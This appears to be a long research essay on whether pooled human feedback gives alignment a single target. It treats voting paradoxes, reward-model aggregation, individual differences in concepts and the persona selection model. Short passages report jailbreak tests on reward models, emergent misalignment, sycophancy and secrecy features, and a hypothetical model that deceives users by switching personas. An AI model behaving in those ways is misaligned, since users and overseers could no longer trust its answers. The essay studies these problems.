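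Tucker and Messick tried this on 39 students, chosen to include liberals and conservatives from both parties, and kept three viewpoints. They treat the strongest as roughly the average person's view, and it accounts for about 90% of the total sum of squares. But they warn that the first viewpoint's share is always very large, because it mostly reflects the general level of the ratings. Here, each student's weight on the strongest viewpoint closely followed that student's average rating (a rank correlation of 0.97). The example is weak evidence of how varied Americans' views were, since the students were picked to differ and the third viewpoint barely stood out from the noise. It does show that people can really disagree even when the average fits their ratings well.

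### A majority that nobody belongs to

Averaging people's concepts can lose detail and, worse, produce a concept that nobody holds. Suppose a town is asked whether each of three people counts as family: a stepfather who has moved out, a lifelong friend, and a cousin nobody has met. A third of the town counts only the stepfather and the friend, another third only the stepfather and the cousin, and the last third only the friend and the cousin. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the average is 2/3 for each person. Rounding gives yes for all three, an answer nobody gave.

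Two thirds of the town say yes to each question, so the average is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) and the majority pattern is (1,1,1). Nobody in the town holds the majority pattern, because everyone excludes someone.

An averaged model could answer yes to all three questions, a pattern nobody holds, or it could answer each one separately, with a two-thirds chance of yes each time. If a switchable model kept one scheme throughout the conversation, its answers would all fit that scheme. A yes about the stepfather would rule out the third scheme, and a yes about the friend would then leave only (1,1,0), so it would answer no about the cousin.

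| Answers to the three questions | Share of the town | Model that answers each question separately | Mixture of the three schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| (1,0,1) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| (0,1,1) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| (1,1,1) | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Any other pattern | 0% | 26% | 0% |

More than half the time, the model that answers each question separately gives a set of answers that nobody holds. Anyone who checked one question at a time would find no error, because the model's rate of yes answers matches the town's on all three.

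Such a check also favours the wrong pattern. The answers (1,1,1) match every resident on two questions out of three, or 67%, while a resident matches another resident picked at random on only 56% of questions on average. A score that counts matching answers would therefore rate (1,1,1) as more typical than any resident's answers, even though no resident gave it. An optimist can reply that (1,1,1) is a decent compromise because it differs from each resident's answers on only one question. Whether alignment by default needs more than that is a separate question.

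These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in real votes. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed that when people vote yes or no on three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. In a California case they describe, no voter was on the winning side of every proposition.

### Differences of emphasis and differences of direction

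If everyone prefers figurative paintings to abstract ones, some strongly and some slightly, the average gets everyone's direction right and misstates only the strength. If some people prefer abstract paintings, the average gets the direction wrong for part of the group. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested which kind of difference people show, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. His model estimated a person's tastes from 10 to 20 of their judgements and then predicted the rest. One version let people differ only in the strength of their preferences, and another let them reverse direction.

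Differences in emphasis were enough to describe how people's tastes in faces varied. In a dataset where 60 people each rated 5,500 faces for attractiveness, no rater's tastes ran against the population's overall. For artworks, 553 raters differed most in how much they favoured abstract over figurative art, and 28% of them fell on the opposite side from the population.

Most people fell near the middle of a single-peaked distribution whose tail extended past zero, so these raters didn't form a separate group. A method like Marti and colleagues' would divide this kind of spread into groups, although Higashi didn't analyse their data, and people's judgements of animals may not vary in the same way as their judgements of paintings.

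How well the average represents people also depended on who did the rating. Among 129 university students in Japan and China who rated 2,345 of the same artworks, 3.1% had tastes that ran against the population's, compared with 9.6% in the larger group. Both figures use a stricter measure than the 28%. Higashi can't say whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale made the difference.

Knowing people's demographics didn't help much either. In one face dataset, he predicted raters' sex and sexual orientation from their estimated tastes with 33% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four groups. This fits Tucker and Messick's suspicion that psychologists had been sorting people by the wrong variables.

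Higashi worked out much of his interpretation after seeing the data, and for art he had only one dataset and one further sample of raters. None of the datasets contains moral judgements. So it is an open question whether judgements of what is "cruel" vary more like judgements of attractive faces, where people differ in emphasis, or more like judgements of abstract paintings.

### What pooled judgements hide

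Evidence that neural networks and people arrive at similar concepts makes natural abstraction more plausible. But this evidence often comes from comparing networks with the pooled judgements of many people. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people, who each picked the odd one out from sets of three images. The researchers compared networks with these answers and also adjusted the networks to reproduce them. In an adjusted network, each image has a single position, regardless of who is looking at it.

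Pooling was reasonable for making the networks better at tasks such as learning a new category from a few examples, and the networks did improve. It also helps because one person's answers are noisy and sparse. Each participant gave about 380 answers, out of more than a billion possible sets of three. But a network that agrees well with the pool could still resemble (1,1,1), which fits the pool better than any resident does and is nobody's view. Agreement with a pool also can't show whether a model holds one blended scheme or many, because in the town both kinds of model answer yes two thirds of the time.

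Pooling judgements can make people look inconsistent even when each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank images A, B and C by how similar they are to a photograph. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two out of three put A above B, two out of three put B above C, and two out of three put C above A, so the majority judgements form a cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in a well-known set of pooled image judgements may arise this way. The dataset doesn't record which answers came from the same person, so nobody can check directly.

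Researchers can avoid some of this by scoring a model against each person separately and then averaging the scores, as *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) does with participants' rankings of face pairs. This way, a model gets no credit for matching an averaged ranking that no participant produced. It can still get a middling average score by fitting some people well and others badly, so the spread of scores matters too.

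*Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a general model of similarity judgements with models tuned to individuals. Eight people had each arranged the same 100 photographs so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers started with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar people in general find two images, and tuned a separate version for each person. On photographs not used for tuning, the general model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.245 with a person's own judgements, compared with 0.314 for the personal versions. The personal version did better for all eight people.

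They then took models that predict each person's brain activity when looking at an image, and tuned them so that images the person found similar would produce similar predicted activity. The models' correlation with the person's judgements was 0.192 before tuning, 0.287 after tuning with general DreamSim, and 0.377 after tuning with the personal version.

On average, tuning on the pooled target, general DreamSim, gave a slightly worse fit than personal tuning. Chong and colleagues also tested whether people who judged images alike ended up with models that were alike, comparing all 28 pairs among eight people. After personal tuning, the similarities between the models tracked the similarities between the people (a correlation of 0.508). After tuning on general DreamSim, they didn't (−0.099, indistinguishable from zero). So the pooled target improved the average fit by about half but didn't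 measurably teach the models how these people differ from one another.

The study was small, with eight people and 100 photographs, and even the best correlations were modest. But it gives some support to the idea that a model can switch between conceptual schemes. Chong and colleagues made the personal versions by adjusting only how much each of DreamSim's 1,792 existing features counted, leaving the model itself unchanged. A model trained on pooled judgements therefore already had much of what it needed to represent particular people, apart from the right weighting of its features.

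### Concepts that don't carry over between languages

The people in most of these studies at least shared a language. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that some concepts have no faithful counterpart in another language, and that the usual tests of multilingual models can't detect this. These tests assume that every concept has an equivalent in other languages and that translating into another language and back loses nothing important.

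One of their examples is the Mandarin phrase *xīn kǔ le*, which a translator might translate as "good job" or "you worked hard". Speakers use it in four kinds of situation, and it conveys what the English leaves out, such as who ranks above whom and who owes whom. A model that always translated it as "good job" would get a perfect score if the reference translations did the same.

Hsieh and Lian treat a concept as a cloud of points. Each point is one use of the word in a sentence, which a language model places according to its context. A mapping between two concepts can preserve only the cloud's centre, or it can also preserve the internal structure, meaning which uses are close to which. They call a pair of concepts unalignable if no mapping preserves both within a chosen tolerance. The centre is an average, so it can fall where nobody uses the word, just as the average person may match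 no real person.

They describe several ways for a match to fail. The other language may lack a distinction that the first requires, as when one has elaborate honorifics and the other has few. The two languages may also divide the whole area of meaning differently. A word's meaning can also change over time. The Mandarin word *qíng* now means feeling or affection, but in classical texts it centred on the facts of a situation, so one English word can match at most one of these meanings.

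A model has to keep the internal structure of a concept to tell from context which use someone means. If it kept only the centre, it would need a default reading, and researchers can measure whose reading that is.

The evidence so far is indirect. Hsieh and Lian cite a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash translated to and from 204 languages. Its scores varied with a language's family and with how much text exists in it, but not significantly with its script. Hsieh and Lian would expect this if the obstacle were deeper than unfamiliar spelling. But the test used only ten sentences per language and a single run, and script is related to the amount of available text.

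Hsieh and Lian studied how nine multilingual models handle Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan. The models' internal representations of Yami were closest to those of related languages such as Filipino, although much of this reflected how little text the models had seen in any of these languages. They then tried to improve translation by concentrating training on neurons that a standard method had identified as language-specific, but this worked no better than concentrating it on randomly chosen neurons. They interpret this to mean that a model can represent a pattern without being able to use it, which is close to the distinction between having a concept and acting on it. They add that a null result in nine models doesn't prove that the two methods are equivalent.

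Their position paper proposes *qíng* as the cleanest test of their measures, since the language and the word stay the same and only the period changes. They also accept that their evidence doesn't refute the simplest objection, that more data would fix the problem.

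## Does alignment by default need everyone to share one scheme?

Wentworth's 2020 argument requires that no rival scheme fits the raters' feedback better than people's real values do. That assumes the raters value roughly the same things. If they don't, training has no single target, and a model that learned one rater's scheme would get another's honest answers wrong. On this view, alignment by default needs people to share a scheme, but Marti and colleagues found that people don't share a single concept even of finches.

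Training on feedback from people who disagree still produces a model. What the model learns depends on how the training method combines their answers.

### The target that pooled feedback creates

Developers usually collect feedback by showing a person two replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to give every reply a score that predicts these choices. Then they adjust the assistant to produce replies with higher scores. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

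P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) is the score of reply a. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, 73% preferring a when a leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. It has no variable for the person choosing, so it treats all disagreement as noise around a score that everyone shares.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied scores learned from raters' choices when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but doesn't appear in the data, such as who the rater is or what instructions she had. They proved that these scores rank replies by a voting rule called Borda count, which here measures how often people prefer a reply to an alternative picked at random.

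*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank replies by how often they win. With these scores, each reply's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each cell below gives the number of people who prefer the row's colour to the column's colour.

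| | Red | Blue | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. If the developers had never offered green, blue would have won three to two, even though nobody's preference between red and blue depends on green.

When raters compare an assistant's replies, the options are whatever the model happened to generate. If it generated many paraphrases of one answer, the scores of other answers can shift too. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that are close to many others, but someone still has to decide when two replies count as close.

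They also point out that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This changes the rule for ranking replies, even if the developers think they are only removing noise. The scores now rank replies by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which is known in voting theory as the Copeland rule. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so the same five people's votes now produce a model that favours blue instead.

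Both winners are plausible. All five people rank red first or second, and a Borda count tends to favour options that many people find acceptable, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. But Wentworth's argument requires feedback to favour what people value over everything else the model might learn, and here the winner depends on a step that nobody meant as a moral choice.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The customers compare replies that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, with replies that don't. If 80% of customers find the mention a nuisance worth −1 and the other 20% find it worth +10, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so mentioning the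 grant does more good than harm. But customers prefer the mention in only 20% of comparisons, so the training makes the assistant mention it less. Ignoring how much people care also has an advantage, since it stops a few people with extreme preferences from dictating what the assistant does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Borda count recovers the average when people's departures from it behave like random noise with the same spread for every option, under a mild condition on the noise. This covers raters who share a scheme but make mistakes. They also proved that no method can always recover the average from such comparisons, however many it has. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar result for as few as two options and two types of user, unless the method knows something about the annotators. An even split could come from people who hardly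 care or from two opposing camps who care a great deal. Under some conditions, a method can tell these populations apart if each person makes two comparisons instead of one.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this approach has the same problem, because it still contains no theory of whose preferences count.

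So when raters disagree, pooled feedback creates a rival to "what people value", even if every rater is honest and careful. In the earlier calculation about raters' habits, the rival came from mistakes and flattery, which better raters would have made rarer. Better raters don't help here, because rater error doesn't cause the gap between the Borda winner and any one person's values.

The theorem assumes a reward model with unlimited comparisons that can give each reply any score. A real reward model has far fewer comparisons and has to generalise from them, probably using concepts from pretraining. If it already has a concept like "what a decent person would want", that concept may fit a modest amount of data about as well as the Borda ranking does. The theorem therefore identifies the ranking a reward model would approach with enough data, but not how close a given model is to it.

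### When the majority contradicts itself

Besides ranking replies, people make judgements that support each other, and these may no longer do so once they are pooled. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each employee favours giving it up only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

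| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three employees is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for the sacrifice while all three reject the sacrifice itself. In the earlier example of the town and its three patterns, nobody held the majority's view of who counts as family, but here nobody could hold the majority's view without contradicting themselves.

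Suppose a developer trains a model on the bottom row. Any consistent scheme gets at least one of the four answers wrong. Each employee's scheme gets exactly one wrong, but so does a scheme that says yes to everything, including the sacrifice that all three employees reject. The pooled labels therefore don't favor any employee's scheme over the one that overrides all three. If each label recorded who gave it, each employee's scheme would fit that employee's answers perfectly.

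The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it must handle every possible combination of individual views, count everyone equally, and settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. The result applies to any group of two or more people judging two claims and the claim that both are true.

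List (2002) shows in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority judgements stay consistent if people can be lined up so that, on each question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, so the group's view is one that somebody holds. The three employees can't be lined up this way. Each is the only dissenter on one question and so would have to stand at an end of the line, but a line has only two ends.

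Pooled rankings usually contain contradictions when people's preferences have no particular structure. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, for general preferences, the chance of a cycle (most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A) approaches certainty as the pool of annotators grows. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, since A would need to score higher than itself. But people's preferences aren't arbitrary. If raters mostly differ along one line, say from cautious to permissive, a large pool needn't produce cycles. How often real disagreement has this structure is an empirical question.

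### Do the things people value need to be the same?

One reply comes from Wentworth's later clarification that the *things* people value are very probably natural abstractions, even if "human values" is not one. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he says that he cares about trousers, windows and trees, not fluctuations in quantum fields. A system that describes the world at the same level has far fewer possible goals to search when it tries to learn what people want, because it can ignore every goal about the exact position of each particle.

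He is doubtful about "human values" mainly because values differ widely between cultures. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, though perhaps only for a mind surrounded mainly by human minds.

This gives reason to expect that people and models share many distinctions, but no reason to expect that they share evaluations, which are the other half of a conceptual scheme. The five people choosing colours agree on what red, blue and green are, yet pooling their preferences still produces a target that most of them would vote against. Two neighbours who quarrel over an oak that shades one garden and shelters the other both know which tree they mean. A model with the concept "tree" can follow their quarrel, but that concept doesn't determine whether it should recommend cutting the oak down.

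Understanding a disagreement is still useful. People can argue about how much liberty matters only because they have roughly the same idea of what liberty is.

Davidson's main argument in his 1974 attack on conceptual schemes was that talk of different points of view makes sense only if there is a common system on which to plot them. The linguist Benjamin Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi contains a metaphysics too alien to match up with English, but he explained that metaphysics in English.

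In Davidson's best-known example, you see a ketch, and your companion, who has good eyesight and a clear view, admires the yawl. Both kinds of boat have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion could be wrong about the boat, but more probably he uses the word "yawl" differently. You can reach that conclusion only by assuming that he sees much the same boat, masts and sea as you do. Without that assumption, his remark could mean anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *conceptual schemes* describes the general lesson as holism about belief, the view that it makes no sense to credit someone with a single belief except against a large background of others.

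If Davidson is right, anyone whose words people can interpret agrees with them about a great many things, and the writers of a model's training text agree with one another about most things. This supports the idea of a large shared core. But most of that agreement may be about ordinary facts, such as the weather or how many masts a boat has. Two sisters can agree about a great many such facts and still disagree about whether to turn off their father's ventilator, and Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out.

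Davidson wrote that if it makes no sense to say that people's schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that everyone shares one either. He meant schemes in the strong sense he was attacking. Under the more modest definition, people's schemes clearly can differ, and the wide agreement he describes lets us measure the difference.

He also thought that nothing forces an interpreter to decide whether a difference lies in someone's concepts or in their beliefs, which is a problem for anyone who trains a model on feedback. Suppose a rater marks advice about fasting as harmful. She may believe that fasting is dangerous, in which case medical evidence could change her mind. Or she may count any encouragement to eat less as harm, whatever the medical facts. She would give the same label either way. A model that copies it learns either a mistake about medicine or a view about harm, and the label alone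 doesn't determine which.

### When one agent's concept translates into another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) replace Davidson's question with a mathematical one. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different concepts. When can one agent be sure that its concepts can be expressed in terms of the other's?

Their answer uses two conditions. Take the air at the two ends of a room, x₁ and x₂, and a concept Λ such as temperature:

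P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × P(x₂ | Λ)

P(Λ | x₁, x₂) = P(Λ | x₁) = P(Λ | x₂)

The first line means that once you know the temperature, the air at one end gives you no further information about the air at the other. The second means that you can learn the temperature from either end alone. A concept that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

The proof is short in the simplest case, where either end of the room alone determines the temperature exactly. Suppose another agent has a concept S that meets the first condition, so S accounts for everything the two ends have in common. If S did not determine the temperature, someone who knew S could measure one end, learn the temperature, and so learn something new about the other end. The first condition rules that out, so S must determine the temperature, and the first agent's concept translates into the second's. If both concepts meet both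 conditions, each translates into the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that their results still hold when the conditions are met with small errors, and that without further assumptions no weaker conditions would guarantee translation. These results make natural abstraction much more precise. Two minds can have matching concepts without a common upbringing or vocabulary if they predict alike and the concepts are of this kind.

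"Family" doesn't look like a natural latent. You can't tell from any part of a household whether the household counts as a family, and people who know everything about it still disagree. "What this woman counts as family" comes much closer. You could probably learn her standard from either half of her letters, and once you know it, reading one half would help you little in predicting what she writes about family in the other. Nobody has tested this with real letters. The conditions for a natural latent favour a concept that specifies whose standard it is.

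People can communicate without matching concepts. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, challenge the assumption that communication requires similar concepts. They review studies in which agreement between people's judgements of word similarity ranged from about 0.44 to 0.66, and one in which people naming computer functions chose the same word only 7% to 18% of the time.

Kabbach and Herbelot's own experiment used word-vector models, which represent each word by numbers computed from the words that occur near it. Two models trained on different collections of text stood in for two speakers with different experiences. To imitate speakers trying to coordinate, the researchers then kept only the dimensions of each model that best reproduced human ratings for a list of word pairs. The models matched the ratings better, but their vocabularies as a whole didn't reliably become more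 alike. Adding dimensions on which the two models were unrelated sometimes made their overall structures more alike. They conclude that communicating is less about maximising agreement than avoiding conflict.

If that holds for people as well as word vectors, an assistant could serve someone well without sharing her concepts. But in the experiment, matching the ratings on a chosen list didn't make the rest of the vocabulary match. That is a warning for developers, because a reward model also learns from a chosen list of comparisons. People repair misunderstandings as they talk, by asking "which cup?" or looking puzzled. An assistant that works alone for several hours has fewer chances to find out that it meant something different by "finished" than the user did.

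### "What she values"

A child can learn the word "mother" without everyone agreeing on who it refers to, because that depends on whose mother is meant. "What she values" is also an indexed concept, meaning one whose content depends on whom it is about. A model can have this concept even if people don't agree on what is valuable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) for how useful reply a is to person z. Standard training drops z and fits a single score r(a), whereas an indexed concept keeps z. On the colour question, an indexed concept records that red is best for two people and blue for three, so there is no need to pick one colour for everyone.

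Researchers already build reward models this way. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small number K of basic scoring functions that all raters share, and then a handful of weights for each rater:

rᵢ(a) = Σₖ wᵢₖ × vₖ(a)

Here vₖ(a) is the score that basic function k gives reply a, and wᵢₖ is how much person i cares about that function. Tucker and Messick's viewpoints have the same form. Once the basic functions are known, the method can estimate a newcomer's weights from very few comparisons. It works to the extent that people differ only in how much they care about the same few considerations.

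Pretraining probably also supplies the concept of what a particular person wants. To continue the story about Linda and David, a base model must keep what David wants separate from what Linda wants. A model that merged the two into "what people want" couldn't follow the story. So the argument for alignment by default allows feedback to single out "what this user wants" instead of "human values". Christiano's corrigible AI relies on a concept of this kind, what its overseer wants.

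This seems to be the best reply to the demand for consensus, but it requires more information about individuals. Developers can't use anonymous feedback to reward a model for getting each person right, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that, in general, anonymous comparisons can't recover even the average across people. Developers would have to record who said what, ask each person several questions, or let the assistant learn about its user in conversation.

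Letting each user supply the values is also a decision. An assistant that pursues whatever its user values would help a user who wants to poison his wife. Few people want that, so developers limit what the assistant will do for any user. Those limits can't come from the user's own values, so choosing them again raises the question of how much people agree.

### Overlap and contested values

Nearly everyone prefers the world as it is to one in which most people have died, and pooling preferences by Borda count keeps such agreement. Suppose every rater prefers X to Y. Any rater who prefers Y to some third option Z must then also prefer X to Z, if her preferences are consistent. So X wins at least as often as Y against every other option, and it also beats Y, which gives it the higher Borda count. On matters like this, alignment by default only needs people's schemes to agree on which outcomes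 are worst, so people don't all have to share one scheme.

Reward models can still get a comparison wrong when everyone agrees on it. Halpern and colleagues explain a theorem about models that compute every score from a limited set of features. Such a model uses the same weights for every reply, so the weights that best fit all the other comparisons can reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

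Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what pooling does in practice. They used a public set of comparisons in which raters had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, without labels showing which standard a rater had used. Then they tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above a safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful reply only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

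The raters here needn't have disagreed about values at all. They answered different questions, and pooling the answers lost much of a prohibition that the harmlessness data contained. (The figures are for reward models, so an assistant trained on them might behave better or worse.)

The researchers found a partial remedy that doesn't rely on consensus. They trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score, then judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its range. A reply that looks terrible from even a few points of view therefore gets a low score. With the better of their two designs, the jailbreak figure fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard combined model. Without the bottom 1% rule, both designs did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model.

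A veto suits catastrophes because people rarely lose much by avoiding what a few others find appalling. But people who agree on which outcomes would be catastrophic can still disagree about which risks are worth taking. Virologists who all dread a pandemic disagree about which experiments are worth the danger, and an AI that shares their dread faces the same question. Much of that disagreement is about facts, though, so evidence can narrow it.

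A veto fails on contested values because every available option appals somebody. Suppose a hospital asks an assistant to draft rules on which visitors count as family. The rules must either include or exclude an unmarried couple without children. The assistant can't give each visitor her own answer, because one rule covers them all. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose that a model should answer with a lottery when majority preferences run in a cycle, so that its answers reflect the lack of a winner. With only two options there is no cycle, and their lottery always picks the majority's choice. The couple's visiting rights would then depend on whose votes the developers collected.

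## What changes if a model can switch between many schemes?

A model that learns to predict text doesn't have to settle on one conceptual scheme. Each document it sees in pretraining has its own author, and the model predicts the next words better if it can work out what sort of author is writing.

### Why prediction rewards many schemes

Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the word that comes next. If the model gave that word probability p, the penalty is −log₂ p bits, which is zero when p is 1 and one bit when p is 1/2.

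We can use Pew's two age groups again to measure how much knowing who is writing improves a model's predictions. People in one group have an 80% chance of calling a same-sex couple with a child a family, and people in the other have a 37% chance. Suppose each group writes half of the letters on the subject. A model that can't tell the two groups' letters apart does best by always giving "yes" a probability of 0.585, for an average loss of 0.98 bits per answer. A model that can tell them apart has an average loss of 0.84 bits.

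To save those 0.14 bits, the model needs both schemes and the cues that show which one applies, such as a mention of grandchildren. Pretraining therefore rewards learning them together. The saving on one answer is small, but it adds up because the same cues also help to predict the writer's vocabulary and politics, and the training text runs to trillions of words.

A model can also infer an author's scheme from what the author has already written. In the invented town where each resident counts two of three people as family, a model that treats the three questions separately has a loss of 2.75 bits on a resident's answers. A model that keeps the town's three schemes apart has a loss of 1.58 bits, because it can use earlier answers to predict later ones. If a resident has said yes to the stepfather and the friend, the model can be certain she will say no to the cousin without knowing anything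 else about her.

This incentive is weaker for schemes that few writers use. A model with limited capacity gains more from modeling common authors accurately than from separating two tiny sects, so it may blend the sects into one. A model could therefore average some schemes together and switch between others. Larger models would probably keep more schemes apart.

A model also infers from context what kind of document it is in. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's message, it continued as if the sentence were a field in a Python file and filled in the file's settings instead of writing a poem.

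### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turn this into a theory of AI assistants. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mainly interact with. They don't claim to have originated the idea, which several researchers had discussed since 2022.

Prompts alone can do some of the selecting. Askell and colleagues (2021) made a base model act as a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. According to the persona selection model, post-training has a similar but more lasting effect. The theory predicts that training on a reply to some input will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a model trained to use archaic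 names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, although it hadn't been trained on the number of states. The theory's explanation is that someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when there were 38. It explains emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow bad training, in the same way.

If post-training mostly selects from what a model already has, the model's earlier concepts should remain afterwards. Researchers can check this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on the post-trained version. Features are also shared between characters. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that respond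 strongly to text in which people show those traits. When the researchers artificially activated one of these features, the Assistant began to show the trait.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions inside models for traits such as "evil" and a tendency to make things up. System prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), examples in the prompt and further training all moved models along these directions. Of the evidence that Marks and colleagues collect, this most directly supports the view that a model can switch between many schemes, because it suggests that prompting and training can change a model in the same way.

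Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant Axis", a direction that measures how much a model is behaving as the Assistant. The Assistant lies at one end, near helpful human professionals, and pushing a model the other way seems to make it stop identifying as an AI. The axis already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent people who behave like assistants.

Marks and colleagues point out weaknesses in this evidence. Features that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later, in which case researchers would mostly find the kept ones. Some features appear only after post-training, although in one study they were under 1% of the total. Many of them relate to refusing requests or questions about the model's own emotions.

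An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits the theory less well. The user's message described a coin flip that would decide between a task the model tends to prefer, such as working out a probability with dice, and one it avoids, such as planning to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, so the model was continuing the user's text and not writing as the Assistant. When heads meant the dice task, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held over many variations, while the base model gave the two outcomes about equal chances. A pure predictor of text would treat the coin as fair, so post-training had changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's turns too. One explanation is that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, and another is that the network itself has acquired preferences.

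Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it has alien aims and only plays the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is that the rule for switching between characters also shapes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the user would still be deceived. Someone who checked every scheme in such a model could find them all honest and miss the deception, because it comes from the rule for switching.

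They are unsure how well the theory will hold up as training grows. Much more post-training could teach a model aims that did not come from any persona, but they also find it plausible that the theory will stay as useful as it has been. Post-training grew a lot during 2025, and they had not noticed the theory becoming a worse guide, though this is an informal impression from people who build the models. The evidence for reuse is stronger, but it concerns traits, which come in degrees. A model can be slightly more sarcastic, for example, so its schemes may be regions in a continuous space rather than distinct items.

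### A superposition of perspectives

Kovač and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2023. Psychologists' questionnaires assume that a person's values stay much the same from week to week, and researchers had begun giving them to language models as if each model were one person. Kovač and colleagues argued that a model is better described as a "superposition of perspectives". The term is a loose analogy with a quantum particle, which takes a definite state only when measured, and the prompt acts as the measurement.

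They tested ChatGPT, in its version of March 2023, with two questionnaires. One measures ten personal values, such as tradition, power and benevolence. The other measures six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. They asked each question separately, so that the model never saw its earlier answers, and repeated the process 50 times with the answer options in different orders. Before the question came some context that should have had nothing to do with values:

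- a short conversation about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke;
- a change of format, so that the question appeared in a chat, a configuration file, or Python, C++ or LaTeX code;
- the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a type of music, such as jazz, reggae or gospel.

The topic and the format of a conversation each significantly changed the scores for all ten personal values and all six cultural dimensions. For example, putting a question in C++ rather than in a chat lowered the benevolence score, and talking about jokes rather than grammar raised the indulgence score. The music paragraphs changed the scores for nine of the personal values and four of the cultural dimensions. Kovač and colleagues report that the shifts were often much larger than those people show over eight years of early adulthood.

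They also measured how well 16 models could take on values on purpose. A prompt told the model that it was, or was answering for, someone who cared far more than others about certain values. The researchers put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

steerability = average score on the targeted values − average score on the others

This comparison added a third questionnaire, on personality.

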